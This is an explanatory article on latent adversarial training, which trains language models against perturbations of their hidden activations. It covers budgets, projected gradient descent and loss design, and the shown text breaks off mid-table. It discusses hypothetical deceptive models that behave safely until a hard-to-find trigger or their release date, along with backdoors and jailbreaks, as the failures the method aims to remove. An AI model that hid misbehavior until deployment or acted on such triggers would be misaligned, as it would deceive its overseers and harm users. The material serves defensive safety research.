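# Adversarial training of agents against perturbations of hidden activations

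## An agent trained against edits to its own activations

Latent adversarial training (LAT) trains a neural network, most often a language model, to keep producing good output when an adversary changes some of its activations, the numbers passing through the network as it computes. Safety researchers took an interest in the method because it might remove bad behavior that nobody has managed to provoke in testing. Here, *agent* means the network being trained, which need not act in any environment.

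A neural network turns one list of numbers into another in stages called layers. An image classifier starts from the brightness of each pixel and ends with a score for each possible label. A language model starts from a piece of text and ends with a probability for each word or word fragment that might come next. Each layer typically computes weighted sums of the previous layer's numbers and passes them through a simple nonlinear function. The weights are the network's parameters, written $\theta$. Training changes them, and they stay fixed while the network is in use. The numbers passed between layers, which differ from input to input, are called hidden activations, or latent state. They are "hidden" only in the sense that they are neither the input nor the output. Anyone who runs the network on their own machine can read and overwrite them.

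We can split the network at some layer into a first part $f$ and a second part $g$. On an input $x$, the hidden activations are $h = f(x)$ and the output is $g(h)$.

Training needs a loss, a number $L$ that is high when the output is bad. For a classifier the usual choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the right label: a probability of 0.9 costs about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 costs about 4.6. The gradient of the loss lists, for every parameter, how fast the loss would rise if that parameter rose. A gradient update takes a small step the other way,

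$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \, \nabla_\theta L,$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the step, and training repeats this over a great many examples. Nothing restricts the calculation to parameters. The gradient with respect to the pixels shows which pixels to brighten or darken to make the loss go *up*, and the gradient with respect to $h$ shows the same for the hidden activations. Adversaries live off those two gradients.

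### Adversarial training on inputs

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) reported that, in every network studied, changes people can hardly see could make the network misclassify images it had classified correctly. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) attributed much of the effect to small changes in many inputs adding up. If a weighted sum has $n$ inputs and its weights have average magnitude $m$, an adversary who moves every input by $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction raises the sum will raise it by $\varepsilon m n$. Images have many pixels, so $n$ is large and the sum can change a lot even when $\varepsilon$ is small.

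The same reasoning gives an attack that takes little compute. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, keeps only the signs, and shifts each pixel by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its sign. On handwritten digits, with pixel values between 0 and 1 and $\varepsilon = 0.25$, this attack raised one network's error rate to 89.4%. Goodfellow and his coauthors then trained the same kind of network on an equal mix of clean and attacked images, generating new attacks as the network changed. Its error rate on attacked images fell to 17.9%.

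Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave this kind of training its standard form:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta,\, x + \delta,\, y) \Big].$$

Here $y$ is the right label, $\delta$ is the perturbation and $S$ is the set of perturbations the adversary may use, such as those that change no pixel by more than $\varepsilon$. The inner maximum is the adversary's problem, and the outer minimum is the training problem. Mądry and his coauthors searched for the worst perturbation with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly takes a step that raises the loss and moves the result back into $S$ if it has left. They then trained the model with the ordinary parameter gradient, computed at the perturbed input.

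The formula is appealing because a small inner maximum guarantees that no perturbation in $S$ can do much damage. PGD does not prove that the maximum is small, since it may miss a higher peak, but Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points on each of several images and kept finding similar losses. Their best network for small color photographs still classified only 46% correctly under the strongest attacks they tried. Even when training achieves the guarantee, it covers only perturbations in $S$.

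### Moving the perturbation inside

The figures so far concern perturbed inputs, but perturbing hidden activations is just as old an idea. In the 2013 paper, Szegedy and colleagues kept a separate pool of adversarial examples for each layer's output and trained the layers above on them. A small digit classifier trained this way got below 1.2% error on clean test images, against 1.6% for a network of the same size with only a standard penalty on large weights. In these early experiments on small networks, they saw gains only when they attacked every layer's output, and examples made at higher layers seemed more useful than those made at the input.

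Goodfellow and colleagues had less success a year later. When they perturbed unbounded hidden activations during training, their networks learned to make the activations very large, so a perturbation of fixed size had little effect. They concluded that perturbing the input was usually better.

*Regularizing Deep Networks Using Efficient Layerwise Adversarial Training* (Sankaranarayanan and Chellappa, 2017) introduced a way to perturb hidden activations that takes little enough computation to use on large image classifiers. While processing one batch of images, the procedure stores the signs of the loss gradient at many layers. On the next batch, it scales those signs and adds them to the activations at the same layers, so it doesn't have to run a separate attack. The method was meant to improve accuracy on ordinary images, and it raised a 56-layer network's accuracy from 91.5% to 94.1% on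 a ten-class benchmark and an older architecture's from 56.1% to 59.2% on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs.

Robustness was a side effect. The table shows how accurately a smaller network classified images altered by Goodfellow's fast gradient sign attack, at three attack sizes.

| Training | No attack | $\varepsilon = 0.02$ | $\varepsilon = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.4% | 67.5% | 34.7% |
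| Against perturbed inputs | 88.7% | 86.4% | 77.1% |
| Against perturbed hidden activations | 91.2% | 88.0% | 68.4% |

The network in the last row was never trained on attacked images. Compared with the network that was, it withstood small attacks slightly better and large attacks clearly worse. Training against one kind of perturbation had partly protected it against another. Later work on safety depends on the hope that this happens more widely.

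Text comes in discrete units, so an adversary cannot change a word by a small amount such as 0.01. Researchers working with language models therefore often perturb the word embeddings, the lists of numbers into which a model first converts its text. Embeddings are technically the first latent state, but they are so close to the input that researchers working on latent adversarial training (LAT) usually treat training on perturbed embeddings as a form of input training.

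### A failure that no search over inputs can find

The safety argument for perturbing a network's hidden activations starts from a limit on input attacks. Paul Christiano illustrated this limit in *Worst-case guarantees* (2019) with a deliberately contrived model that behaves well until its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a codebreaking challenge and still unfactored when he wrote. The model can easily recognize the factors, because checking them takes one multiplication. An adversary who has to produce them must factor the number, even if they understand the model perfectly. Adversarial training on inputs would therefore run forever without finding the fault, and the model would still behave badly if somebody later published the factors and they appeared in its input.

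In *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, Evan Hubinger (2019) pointed out that the trick works with any condition that is easier to check than to bring about. The condition can be ordinary. For example, a model that acts safe only until its release could use the date to tell whether it has been released, if its training data contain enough web text to show roughly when training took place.

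Christiano proposed relaxing the adversary's task by letting it offer a *pseudo-input* instead of an actual input. A pseudo-input describes a situation, such as "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048", and the overseer judges how the model would behave there. Christiano set two conditions. A model must be able to behave acceptably on every pseudo-input without too much difficulty, and the adversary must be able to easily find a pseudo-input on which the model would misbehave, if one exists. The first condition rules out descriptions like "inputs that would make the model want to kill everyone", which no model could pass. Hubinger proposed weighting descriptions instead of banning some of them, with a score that combines how likely a description is to come true after release with how likely the model is to misbehave if it does.

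Somebody, or another model, must then work out what the agent would do in a situation that nobody can construct. In early 2018, Christiano had mentioned a more direct approach, which is to let the adversary control part of the model's internal computation, constrained enough that it cannot trivially cause a disaster.

### The Agent and the Surgeon

Adam Jermyn's *Latent Adversarial Training* (2022) turned that route into a training procedure and presented it as a form of relaxed adversarial training. The procedure trains a model, the Agent, against an adversary, the Surgeon. Each round has three steps.

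1. The Agent processes an input $x$, producing hidden activations $h$ and an output $g(h)$.
2. The Surgeon, which sees the input, the activations and the output, searches for an edit $\delta$ such that the new output $g(h + \delta)$ has a high loss.
3. A gradient update changes the Agent's parameters to lower the perturbed loss $L(g(h + \delta))$, with $\delta$ held constant.

Holding $\delta$ constant is a simplification that has its own consequences. The update treats the edit as a fixed list of numbers, even though changing the Agent slightly would also change the edit slightly.

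The Surgeon can search by following the gradient of the loss with respect to each activation, or by trying random edits and favoring the ones that do damage. Jermyn wanted it to resemble a fuzzer, a program that feeds software odd data until something breaks. A Surgeon built as a large neural network might have its own aims and could use its access to train the Agent to share them. Jermyn suspected that a simple Surgeon could keep up as Agents grew, but called this "just an intuition" and conceded that the approach looks much less appealing if the intuition is wrong.

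In Christiano's example, one activation, $c$, is near 1 when the text contains the factors of RSA-2048 and near 0 otherwise, and the later layers produce harmful output when $c$ is near 1. An adversary that can change only the input gets no help from the gradient, because every wrong pair of factors leaves $c$ near 0. The Surgeon can add 1 to $c$ without finding the factors. Even if it has to try the activations one at a time, this takes far less computation than factoring a 617-digit number. The harmful output then appears on an ordinary input, the loss is high, and the update weakens the connection between $c$ and the harmful output. If training succeeds, the Agent may still recognize the factors, but it no longer responds to them with harmful output. Jermyn compared the Surgeon's edits to intrusive thoughts that the Agent learns not to act on.

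The example assumes a tidy switch. In a comment on Jermyn's post, Zeyu Qin doubted the general claim, writing that selectively modifying the inner state "is not easier" than searching the input space. Qin gave no reasons, but the doubt deserves an answer, which has two parts.

There are at least as many harmful edits as harmful inputs if the Surgeon may make edits of any size. If some input $x'$ causes a failure, then on any other input $x$ the edit $\delta = f(x') - f(x)$ changes the activations to those $x'$ would produce, so the later layers fail in the same way. The Surgeon does need limits on the size of $\delta$, and any such limit weakens this argument.

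Whether a harmful edit is easy to find is an empirical question, and Sankaranarayanan and Chellappa have some evidence that favors Jermyn. They took a classifier with no adversarial training and perturbed it with gradients left over from the previous image. These perturbations had almost no effect when applied to the pixels alone, but cut accuracy from 92.4% to 21.7% when applied at all the layers. A purpose-made attack on the pixels at the same nominal strength cut it only to 41.6%. However, an adversary that edits every layer can change more of the network, and causing ordinary mistakes is very different from uncovering one rare behavior. Qin's doubt still mostly holds where a behavior depends on thousands of activations together, or where the agent's internals are hard to read.

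### Standing in for failures that nobody has found

In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) train models against edits to their activations, although hardly anyone who uses a deployed chatbot can make such edits. Their threat model assumes an attacker with no access to the latent space. They want a model that holds up when the world after release differs from development in ways its developers did not foresee, and resistance to latent perturbations is not itself their goal. The edits stand in for what developers might miss, including trojans (behaviors planted during training that a particular trigger sets off), jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its safety rules), attacks not yet invented, and events too rare to have turned up in testing.

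Their objective differs from input training only in where the perturbation enters:

$$\text{inputs:} \quad \min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\|\delta_i\| \le \varepsilon} L\big(g(f(x_i + \delta_i)),\, y_i\big)$$

$$\text{hidden activations:} \quad \min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\|\delta_i\| \le \varepsilon} L\big(g(f(x_i) + \delta_i),\, y_i\big)$$

The sum runs over training examples, and $\varepsilon$ is the budget, the largest perturbation allowed. Casper and colleagues expect the second adversary to find failures that the first would miss, because a network's later layers represent its input in a more compressed and abstract form. Thousands of differently worded requests for the same dangerous instructions might produce similar activations at some layer, so one edit there could have the same effect as all of them. They present this as a hypothesis to test experimentally.

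Edits to activations are an imperfect substitute for real inputs. Some edits produce activations that no real input could, so part of the training may go toward preventing failures that will never occur. Casper and colleagues think this freedom is what makes the method promising, since an adversary limited to activations that known inputs produce would find only known failures. A real input can also move the activations further than the budget allows, so an agent might withstand every permitted edit and still fail on an untested prompt. Experimenters who share this threat model therefore cannot rely on the perturbed loss alone and have to test their agents on trojans and unfamiliar attacks.

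## What the adversary is allowed to change

The worst-case loss depends on the set $S$ of perturbations that the adversary may use. If $S$ contains only $\delta = 0$, LAT is ordinary training. If $S$ contains every perturbation, the adversary wins no matter what the agent has learned. Jermyn illustrates this with a language model that should never output the word "kill". The model's last step gives every word a score, and words with higher scores are more probable. Suppose "kill" scores −10 and the best alternative scores 8. An adversary that can edit the scores adds 30 to "kill", and the model outputs it almost every time. Training might push the score down to −50, but then the adversary would add 70, so the perturbed loss never falls.

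Jermyn would therefore keep the Surgeon out of the last few layers. As long as this excluded region doesn't grow with the model, he thinks researchers could plausibly use interpretability tools to read the network's internals there and catch anything suspicious. He would also let the Surgeon change no more than about 10% of the activations in a layer, because otherwise it could replace the model's entire state. Finally, he would limit the size of each change, since adding 5 to a neuron's activation might be fine, but an extreme change to even one neuron can probably break the output in unhelpful ways.

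He expected researchers to find the right limits by experimenting on small models, perhaps starting with tight limits and loosening them as the agent improves. If the adversary is too strong, the agent does badly after every edit, which is easy to notice. An adversary that is too weak is harder to detect because the perturbed loss is low, as it also is when training succeeds.

### One large change or many small ones

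A commenter on Jermyn's post used the RSA-2048 example to object to limiting each activation separately. Suppose the activation that serves as the switch is very large when the factors are present and very small otherwise. An adversary that can change each activation only slightly cannot flip this switch directly, so it would have to find small changes to many earlier activations that together make that activation large. If only changes that imitate the factors work, finding them may be as hard as factoring the number.

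The commenter suggested a shared budget that limits the combined size of all changes, so the adversary can make a few large changes or many small ones. The budget can limit either the perturbation's L1 norm, which is the sum of the sizes of its changes, or its L2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of their squares.

Suppose a layer has four activations, the last of which is the switch. The switch is 0 on ordinary text, and the later layers produce harmful output when it exceeds 4. If the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations is $(0.1, -0.2, 0.2, 0.4)$, a small perturbation $\delta$ raises the loss by about $0.1\delta_1 - 0.2\delta_2 + 0.2\delta_3 + 0.4\delta_4$. The table shows the permitted perturbation that maximizes this sum under each kind of limit.

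| Limit | Perturbation | Predicted rise in loss | Change to the switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each activation changes by at most 1 | (1, −1, 1, 1) | 0.9 | 1 |
| L1 norm at most 6 | (0, 0, 0, 6) | 2.4 | 6 |
| L2 norm at most 6 | (1.2, −2.4, 2.4, 4.8) | 3.0 | 4.8 |

The adversary can flip the switch under either shared budget, but not under the cap. Raising the cap to 5 would allow it to flip the switch, but would also allow it to change every other activation by up to 5. In a layer of 4,096 activations, a realistic width for a language model, that permits a perturbation with an L2 norm of 320. The adversary could then rewrite the whole layer, which Jermyn's 10% rule was supposed to prevent.

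The L1 budget works well here because the switch occupies a single activation, but other networks may not store concepts that way. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (Assogba, Cortellazzi et al., 2026) suggests that many concepts may share each activation, which would explain why edits aimed at one behavior disturb others. If the switch were the pattern $(0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5)$, moving 6 units along it would take the perturbation $(3, 3, 3, 3)$. Its L2 norm is still 6, but its L1 norm is 12. An L2 budget allows equal movement in every direction, which helps when nobody knows how the network stores the relevant concept. The language-model experiments described below all use L2 budgets.

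The adversary may fail to find the right edit even when its budget permits it. An adversary that follows the gradient under an L2 budget changes each activation in proportion to that activation's gradient. If the switch has a gradient of 0.4 and each of 4,095 other activations has a gradient of 0.05, a single step with a budget of 6 moves the switch by only about 0.7. If the loss doesn't respond to the switch until the switch passes 4, a switch that starts below 4 has zero gradient, so the step doesn't move it.

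Jermyn accepted the objection. He wanted to derive the cap from the agent's weights, so that the Surgeon could not push activations beyond what the network could produce. If weights and inputs are about 1, a network with $d$ layers of $N$ neurons can produce activations as large as $N^d$. That is a billion for three layers of 1,000 neurons, so this cap would rule out very little. He proposed a tighter bound, the product of the largest eigenvalue of each layer's weights. (For weight matrices in general, the largest singular value is the right quantity, since a matrix with small eigenvalues can still stretch some inputs a great deal.) He also liked the idea of replacing the hard limit with a penalty on the size of an edit, so that the Surgeon would have to trade off size against damage.

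### Projected gradient descent, step by step

Once $S$ is fixed, the adversary usually searches it with PGD. With an L2 budget $\varepsilon$ at one layer, the search works as follows.

1. Run the agent's earlier layers once to get $h = f(x)$, and set $\delta$ to zero or to a small random vector.
2. Run the later layers on $h + \delta$ and compute the loss and its gradient with respect to $\delta$.
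3. Take a step of length $\eta$ along the gradient, $u = \delta + \eta\, \nabla_\delta L / \|\nabla_\delta L\|_2$.
4. If $u$ is longer than the budget, shrink it to fit: $\delta \leftarrow u \cdot \min(1,\ \varepsilon / \|u\|_2)$.
5. Go back to step 2, and stop after a fixed number of rounds.

The agent's parameters stay fixed throughout. These steps describe an untargeted adversary, which raises the loss on the desired output. A targeted adversary instead lowers the loss on its target output. The projection in step 4 depends on the norm. With a cap on the change to each activation, the projection clips any change that exceeds the cap. If the changes exceed an L1 budget, it shrinks them all by the same amount and sets any smaller than that amount to zero.

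Projection can also shift more of the budget to the activations where it does more damage. In the four-activation example, take a budget of 6 and steps of length 4. The first step leads to $(0.8, -1.6, 1.6, 3.2)$, which is within the budget. Suppose only the switch affects the loss from there. The second step then gives $(0.8, -1.6, 1.6, 7.2)$, whose norm is about 7.6, and projection shrinks it to about $(0.6, -1.3, 1.3, 5.7)$. The switch has now moved by about 5.7, compared with 4.8 for a single step of length 6.

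The search accounts for much of the computation in LAT. He, Lin and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* that eight PGD steps take about two-thirds of the total.

### Which layers and which tokens

Most language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or word fragments) and keep a vector of activations, called the residual stream, for each one. This vector starts as the token's embedding, and each layer takes it as input and adds its output to it. Casper and colleagues also tried editing the queries, keys and values, the vectors a transformer uses to pass information between tokens, but consistently got their best results from editing the residual stream.

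They edited one layer at a time and chose it by trial: layer 3 of 24 in a text classifier, and layer 4 of 32 in the chatbot Llama-2-7B-chat. To compare layers fairly in the text classifier, they set each layer's budget to a fixed proportion of the size of its activations. In their image classifier, the adversary edited the output of the last convolutional block, with only an averaging step and the final scoring layer still to come. Jermyn would probably have advised against edits that late, yet training against them worked well. Apparently, a tight enough budget can keep the adversary from winning trivially even close to the output.

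In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) usually got better results by editing several layers at once. They used four evenly spaced layers, each with its own L2 budget $\varepsilon$. These were layers 8, 16, 24 and 30 when training against jailbreaks, and layers 4, 12, 20 and 28 when removing backdoors (also called trojans). Layers add to the residual stream instead of replacing it, so four edits in the same direction can shift it by as much as $4\varepsilon$ if the layers between them don't change the edits.

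One experiment used an unlearning method that trains a model to turn its activations for hazardous text into a fixed random vector at a chosen layer. When the adversary edited activations two layers earlier, the model failed to unlearn unless the adversary had a smaller budget.

Sheshadri and colleagues let the adversary edit activations only at the tokens of the prompt. The adversary searches for edits that make a harmful reply likely, and they then train the agent to give a harmless reply under the same edits. The two replies consist of different tokens, so an edit at the tenth token of one would make little sense in the other. In their work on text classifiers, He and colleagues restrict the edits to a window at the end of the text, typically the last 20 tokens, to defend against attacks that append adversarial tokens.

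The number of tokens also affects what a budget means. If the adversary spreads a single L2 budget of 6 evenly over 100 tokens, each token's vector moves by 0.6. If each token gets its own budget of 6, the total perturbation can have an L2 norm of 60. Budgets from different experiments are comparable only if they all apply to each token separately or all apply to the tokens together.

Two other papers from 2026 give settings for quite different purposes. In *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits*, Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues train models to disagree with statements such as "I insult people" while the adversary pushes them to agree. In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, Duddu and He train models not to reveal private details from the documents they process.

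| | Where the adversary edits | L2 budget | PGD steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merzouk and colleagues | embeddings and layers 8, 16, 24, 30 | 6 | 16 |
| Assogba and colleagues | embeddings and layers 8, 16, 24 | 6 | 16 |
| He and colleagues, standard LAT | one layer, last 20 tokens | chosen for each model | 8 |
| Duddu and He | one layer | 2 | 8 |

Merzouk and colleagues also tested layer and budget separately on Qwen3-8B. When they edited a single layer, layers 8 to 16 gave the largest gains, and the embeddings and final layers gave much smaller ones. They suggest that the middle layers represent more than the surface features of the text but don't yet determine the output. Casper and colleagues had found earlier layers best, though in a different kind of model on a different task. Editing all five places together took fewer training steps to reach a given level of robustness than editing any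 one of them.

Larger budgets kept improving robustness in their tests, but only slightly beyond $\varepsilon = 1$. They take this as reassurance that their choice of 6 needs no fine-tuning, but it could also mean that the search rarely finds perturbations as large as 6. If each PGD step changes an activation by at most 0.001, the rate Assogba and colleagues report for their own search, 16 steps change it by at most 0.016, and a vector of 4,096 activations moves by at most about 1 in L2 norm, however large the budget. Other step rules can move it further, so it would help if papers reported the size of the perturbations their adversaries found as well as the budget.

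The same settings can have very different effects on different models. Assogba and colleagues used the same settings on four models and measured utility as the average score for knowledge, instruction following and fluency. Utility fell by 1.7 points in Qwen-2.5-7B, 8.7 in Gemma-2-2B, 23.7 in Gemma-2-9B and 48.3 in Llama-3.1-8B. They don't isolate the cause. A budget of 6 may be larger relative to some models' activations than to others', and layer 24 is near the end of Gemma-2-2B but only a little past the middle of Gemma-2-9B. Casper and colleagues concede that the size of a latent perturbation is hard to interpret and that they know no principled way to choose it.

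### Activations that no input can produce

A layer that computes two activations from a single number $x$ shows how an edit can create a state that no input would:

$$h_1 = \max(0, x), \qquad h_2 = \max(0, -x).$$

Suppose a layer computes two activations from a number $x$, $\max(0, x)$ and $\max(0, -x)$, which are never both positive. An input of 1 gives $(1, 0)$. With an L2 budget of 1, the adversary can add $(0, 1)$ and feed the later layers $(1, 1)$, which no $x$ produces. It cannot reach $(0, 1)$, which the input −1 produces, because the change $(-1, 1)$ has a norm of about 1.4. The mismatch between the activations that inputs produce and those the adversary can reach is greater in language models. The finitely many prompts of a given length produce isolated points in a continuous space, and the adversary can move anywhere between them within its budget.

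Casper and colleagues describe latent attacks as a relaxation of input attacks. Relaxing an optimization problem means enlarging the set of allowed solutions, often because the larger set is easier to search. Let $R$ be the set of activations that the inputs we worry about would produce. If the adversary can reach all of $R$ from $f(x)$, then

$$\max_{h' \in R} L(g(h'), y) \;\le\; \max_{\delta \in S} L(g(f(x) + \delta), y).$$

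A low value on the right then guarantees a low value on the left, even for inputs that nobody can construct, such as one containing the factors of RSA-2048. This guarantee holds only if the budget is large enough to cover $R$ and PGD comes close to the true maximum on the right.

A budget that large can also make the required behavior impossible. In the two-activation example, a budget of 1.5 lets the adversary turn the activations for $x = 1$ into those for $x = -1$. If the agent is supposed to answer "positive" to one and "negative" to the other, no choice of parameters can make it do both, because the later layers receive identical activations. The guarantee is therefore most useful when the same output is acceptable for every input in $R$, such as a refusal to give dangerous instructions. Even then, the agent may lose some of its ordinary ability while learning to handle states like $(1,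 1)$ that will never occur.

To keep perturbations closer to realistic activations, Casper and colleagues clip the perturbed activations to the range between the lowest and highest values that any neuron takes in the current batch. This rules out extreme values but not impossible combinations, so $(1, 1)$ would still pass. They also tried a normalized distance, which multiplies each component of $\delta$ by the standard deviation of that activation across the batch, so that activations that vary more can move further. They found no clear difference in results between this and an ordinary norm.

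Scaling activations one by one ignores that they can also vary together. Sheshadri and colleagues tested a whitened version of the budget when training a model to forget the Harry Potter books. They used principal component analysis to find the directions in which activations varied across passages from the books and generic rewrites of them. They then limited the perturbation in rescaled coordinates, where the variation is equal in every direction, and converted it back before adding it to the residual stream. They hoped to find edits that preserve a passage's meaning while stopping the model from recognizing it as Harry Potter. The model forgot less but kept more of its general ability. They had also switched to training a small set of added parameters, so the whitening may not explain all of the difference.

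All three methods use a sample of text to determine which activations are realistic, which makes rare failures harder to find. An input containing the factors of RSA-2048 would flip the switch in the commenter's example, so the flipped state is reachable, but no training batch contains such an input. If the activations in a batch range from −3 to 3, clipping prevents the switch from reaching 4, the value required to flip it. If the switch has a standard deviation of 0.01 on ordinary text, a normalized budget of 6 lets the adversary move it by only 0.06. Casper and colleagues add a minimum allowance for activations that barely vary, but an adversary using their normalized distance could flip this switch only if that minimum were large.

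## How the loss on perturbed outputs is built

A perturbation changes the agent's output from $g(f(x))$ to $g(f(x)+\delta)$. To train on the changed output, a designer has to pick one loss for the adversary's search and one for the agent's update. The simplest design uses the same loss for both, and the adversary raises it while the agent lowers it. Most language-model work uses two different losses, so the agent doesn't necessarily train on the perturbation that raises its own loss the most.

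Below, $P_\delta(y)$ is the probability that the perturbed agent gives to an output $y$, and $P_0(y)$ is the probability it gives with no perturbation.

### One loss, raised and lowered

Casper and colleagues use an untargeted adversary. With the usual loss, their objective is

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\|\delta_i\| \le \varepsilon} \big[ -\log P_{\delta_i}(y_i) \big].$$

The correct output for example $i$ is $y_i$, such as the label "describes an injury" in the text-classification task. The adversary chooses a separate perturbation for each example to increase the bracketed loss, and the outer minimization is over the parameters of both $f$ and $g$. If $y_i$ is a passage of text, its probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the bracketed loss is the sum of the per-token losses.

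Here the adversary's loss is the exact opposite of the agent's. If a perturbation cuts the probability of the right label from 0.9 to 0.2, the loss rises from 0.11 to 1.61, and the agent's update works on that same 1.61. (Agents that act over many steps often have no single right output, so their loss has to come from rewards.)

An untargeted adversary needs no example of the failure, which is useful when nobody knows what the failure will look like. The drawback is that any wrong output counts as success. If the agent should refuse, an adversary that turns the reply into gibberish succeeds as much as one that extracts instructions for a bomb.

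### Pushing the agent toward a chosen failure

The targeted version of Sheshadri and colleagues gives each prompt two completions: a harmless one, $y$, and a harmful one, $\tilde y$. In its basic form, the adversary lowers the loss on $\tilde y$, and the agent then learns to produce $y$ under the same perturbation. For their jailbreak experiments they gave each side a second term:

$$L_{\text{adversary}} = -\log P_\delta(\tilde y) - \log\big(1 - P_\delta(y)\big)$$

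$$L_{\text{agent}} = \underbrace{-\log P_\delta(y)}_{\text{toward}} \; \underbrace{- \log\big(1 - P_\delta(\tilde y)\big)}_{\text{away}}$$

Both sides minimize their own loss. The "toward" term is low when the harmless completion is likely, and the "away" term is low when the harmful one is unlikely. Both terms come from *HarmBench* (2024), a benchmark of attacks on language models that also introduced a defense. That defense trained a model against adversarial text added to its prompts, so it perturbed inputs rather than hidden activations.

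The adversary's loss is the agent's loss with the two completions swapped. That is different from its opposite, as two possible perturbations show.

| Effect on the agent | $P_\delta(y)$ | $P_\delta(\tilde y)$ | Adversary's loss | Agent's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It usually complies | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.62 | 3.22 |
| It mostly writes gibberish | 0.001 | 0.01 | 4.61 | 6.92 |

The adversary picks the perturbation that makes the agent comply, because that perturbation gives the adversary a lower loss. The perturbation that produces gibberish would have raised the agent's loss more than twice as much. The agent's perturbed loss is therefore no longer its worst-case loss, even if the adversary's search is perfect. This is mostly a good tradeoff for safety, since the training targets the failure people care about. But it affects whether the usual parameter update follows the gradient of the loss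 it is supposed to lower.

In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) perturb word embeddings with an even simpler adversary, which only makes the harmful completion more likely. They considered running one attack to make the harmless completion less likely and another to make the harmful one more likely, and using each in the matching loss term, but left this for future work because a second attack takes more computation.

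A targeted objective can still use exact opposites. Assogba and colleagues write theirs as a single quantity, the loss on the harmless completion minus the loss on the harmful one:

$$\min_\theta \max_{\delta} \; \big[-\log P_\delta(y) + \log P_\delta(\tilde y)\big].$$

This depends only on the ratio of the harmful completion's probability to the harmless one's. The ratio is 6 in the table's first row and 10 in the second, so this adversary would choose the gibberish.

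### Why the away term fades

Training reduces the probability $p$ of a single harmful token by lowering the token's score. The slope of $-\log(1-p)$ with respect to that score is $p$, so training pushes the score down less as the token becomes unlikely. Assogba and colleagues instead minimize $\log p$, whose slope is $1-p$.

| $p$ | $-\log(1-p)$ | Slope | $\log p$ | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.30 | 0.90 | −0.11 | 0.10 |
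| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.50 | −0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.10 | −2.30 | 0.90 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | −4.61 | 0.99 |

With $-\log(1-p)$, training pushes hard while the harmful token is likely and almost stops once its probability falls to 1%. The $\log p$ version pushes weakly at first and harder as the token becomes less likely, and it has no minimum. Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, write the toward and $\log p$ terms as one log ratio. In that form, cutting the probability of the harmful completion from one in a million to one in ten million lowers the loss as much as raising the probability of the refusal from 10% to 100%.

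Xhonneux and colleagues use the $\log p$ version anyway, but once any term has improved past a chosen value, further improvement in it counts for a thousandth as much. They also tried $-\log(1-p)$, but the trade-off was considerably worse, and they could not find a model that was robust and still reasonably useful. Sheshadri and colleagues trained useful models with $-\log(1-p)$, but they also perturbed deeper layers, so we can't tell from these two results which away term is better in general.

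Part of the disagreement might come from whether $P$ refers to the whole reply or to each token. If a harmful reply has 50 tokens, each with probability 0.9, the agent is close to writing it out, but the whole reply has a probability of only about 0.005. An away term computed on the whole reply is therefore already near zero, while the same term computed on each token and summed is about 115. HarmBench and Sheshadri et al. both write their refusal losses with the probability of the whole completion, so anyone implementing these losses should check which version the code uses.

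### Preferences instead of probabilities

To remove backdoors, Sheshadri and colleagues built the loss from direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains a model on pairs of replies to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. DPO compares the agent with a frozen copy of the model from before training, whose probabilities are $P_{\text{ref}}$. It asks how far the agent has shifted toward the preferred reply and away from the rejected one:

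$$m = \beta \left[ \log \frac{P_\delta(y)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y)} - \log \frac{P_\delta(\tilde y)}{P_{\text{ref}}(\tilde y)} \right].$$

The constant $\beta$ scales $m$. The agent minimizes $-\log \sigma(m)$, where $\sigma(m) = 1/(1+e^{-m})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. At the start of training, with no perturbation, $m$ is 0 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose the frozen copy assigns probability 0.8 to the harmless reply and 0.1 to the harmful one, and a perturbation changes the agent's probabilities to 0.1 and 0.6. With $\beta = 0.1$, $m$ falls to −0.39 and the loss rises to 0.91.

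The adversary minimizes $-\log \sigma(-m)$, the same loss with the replies swapped. This isn't the negative of the agent's loss either, but the difference hardly affects the search. Lowering $m$ lowers the adversary's loss and raises the agent's, so both losses rank perturbations in the same order of strength. Their gradients with respect to $\delta$ also lie along the same line, so PGD with steps of fixed length finds the same perturbation whether it minimizes the adversary's loss or maximizes the agent's.

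The frozen copy runs without the perturbation. When Xhonneux and colleagues perturbed the copy too, in the embedding version of their method, training became unstable. They explain that the copy's unperturbed probabilities for the safe answer are roughly the desirable ones, so perturbing the copy makes it a worse reference. They also replaced the DPO loss with $(h - \tfrac{1}{2\beta})^2$, where $h$ is the bracketed expression above without its factor $\beta$. With $\beta = 0.25$, this loss is smallest at $h = 2$ and rises beyond it, which removes the agent's incentive to keep making an unlikely reply less likely. Their adversary still only raises the probability of the harmful reply, so its objective is not the negative of this loss.

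### Making the agent forget

In unlearning, the adversary tries to restore the unwanted knowledge, and the agent learns to respond without it. Sheshadri and colleagues tested three versions, and Duddu and He use a related loss to protect private details.

| To be forgotten or withheld | The adversary | The agent, under the perturbation | Exact opposites? |
|---|---|---|---|
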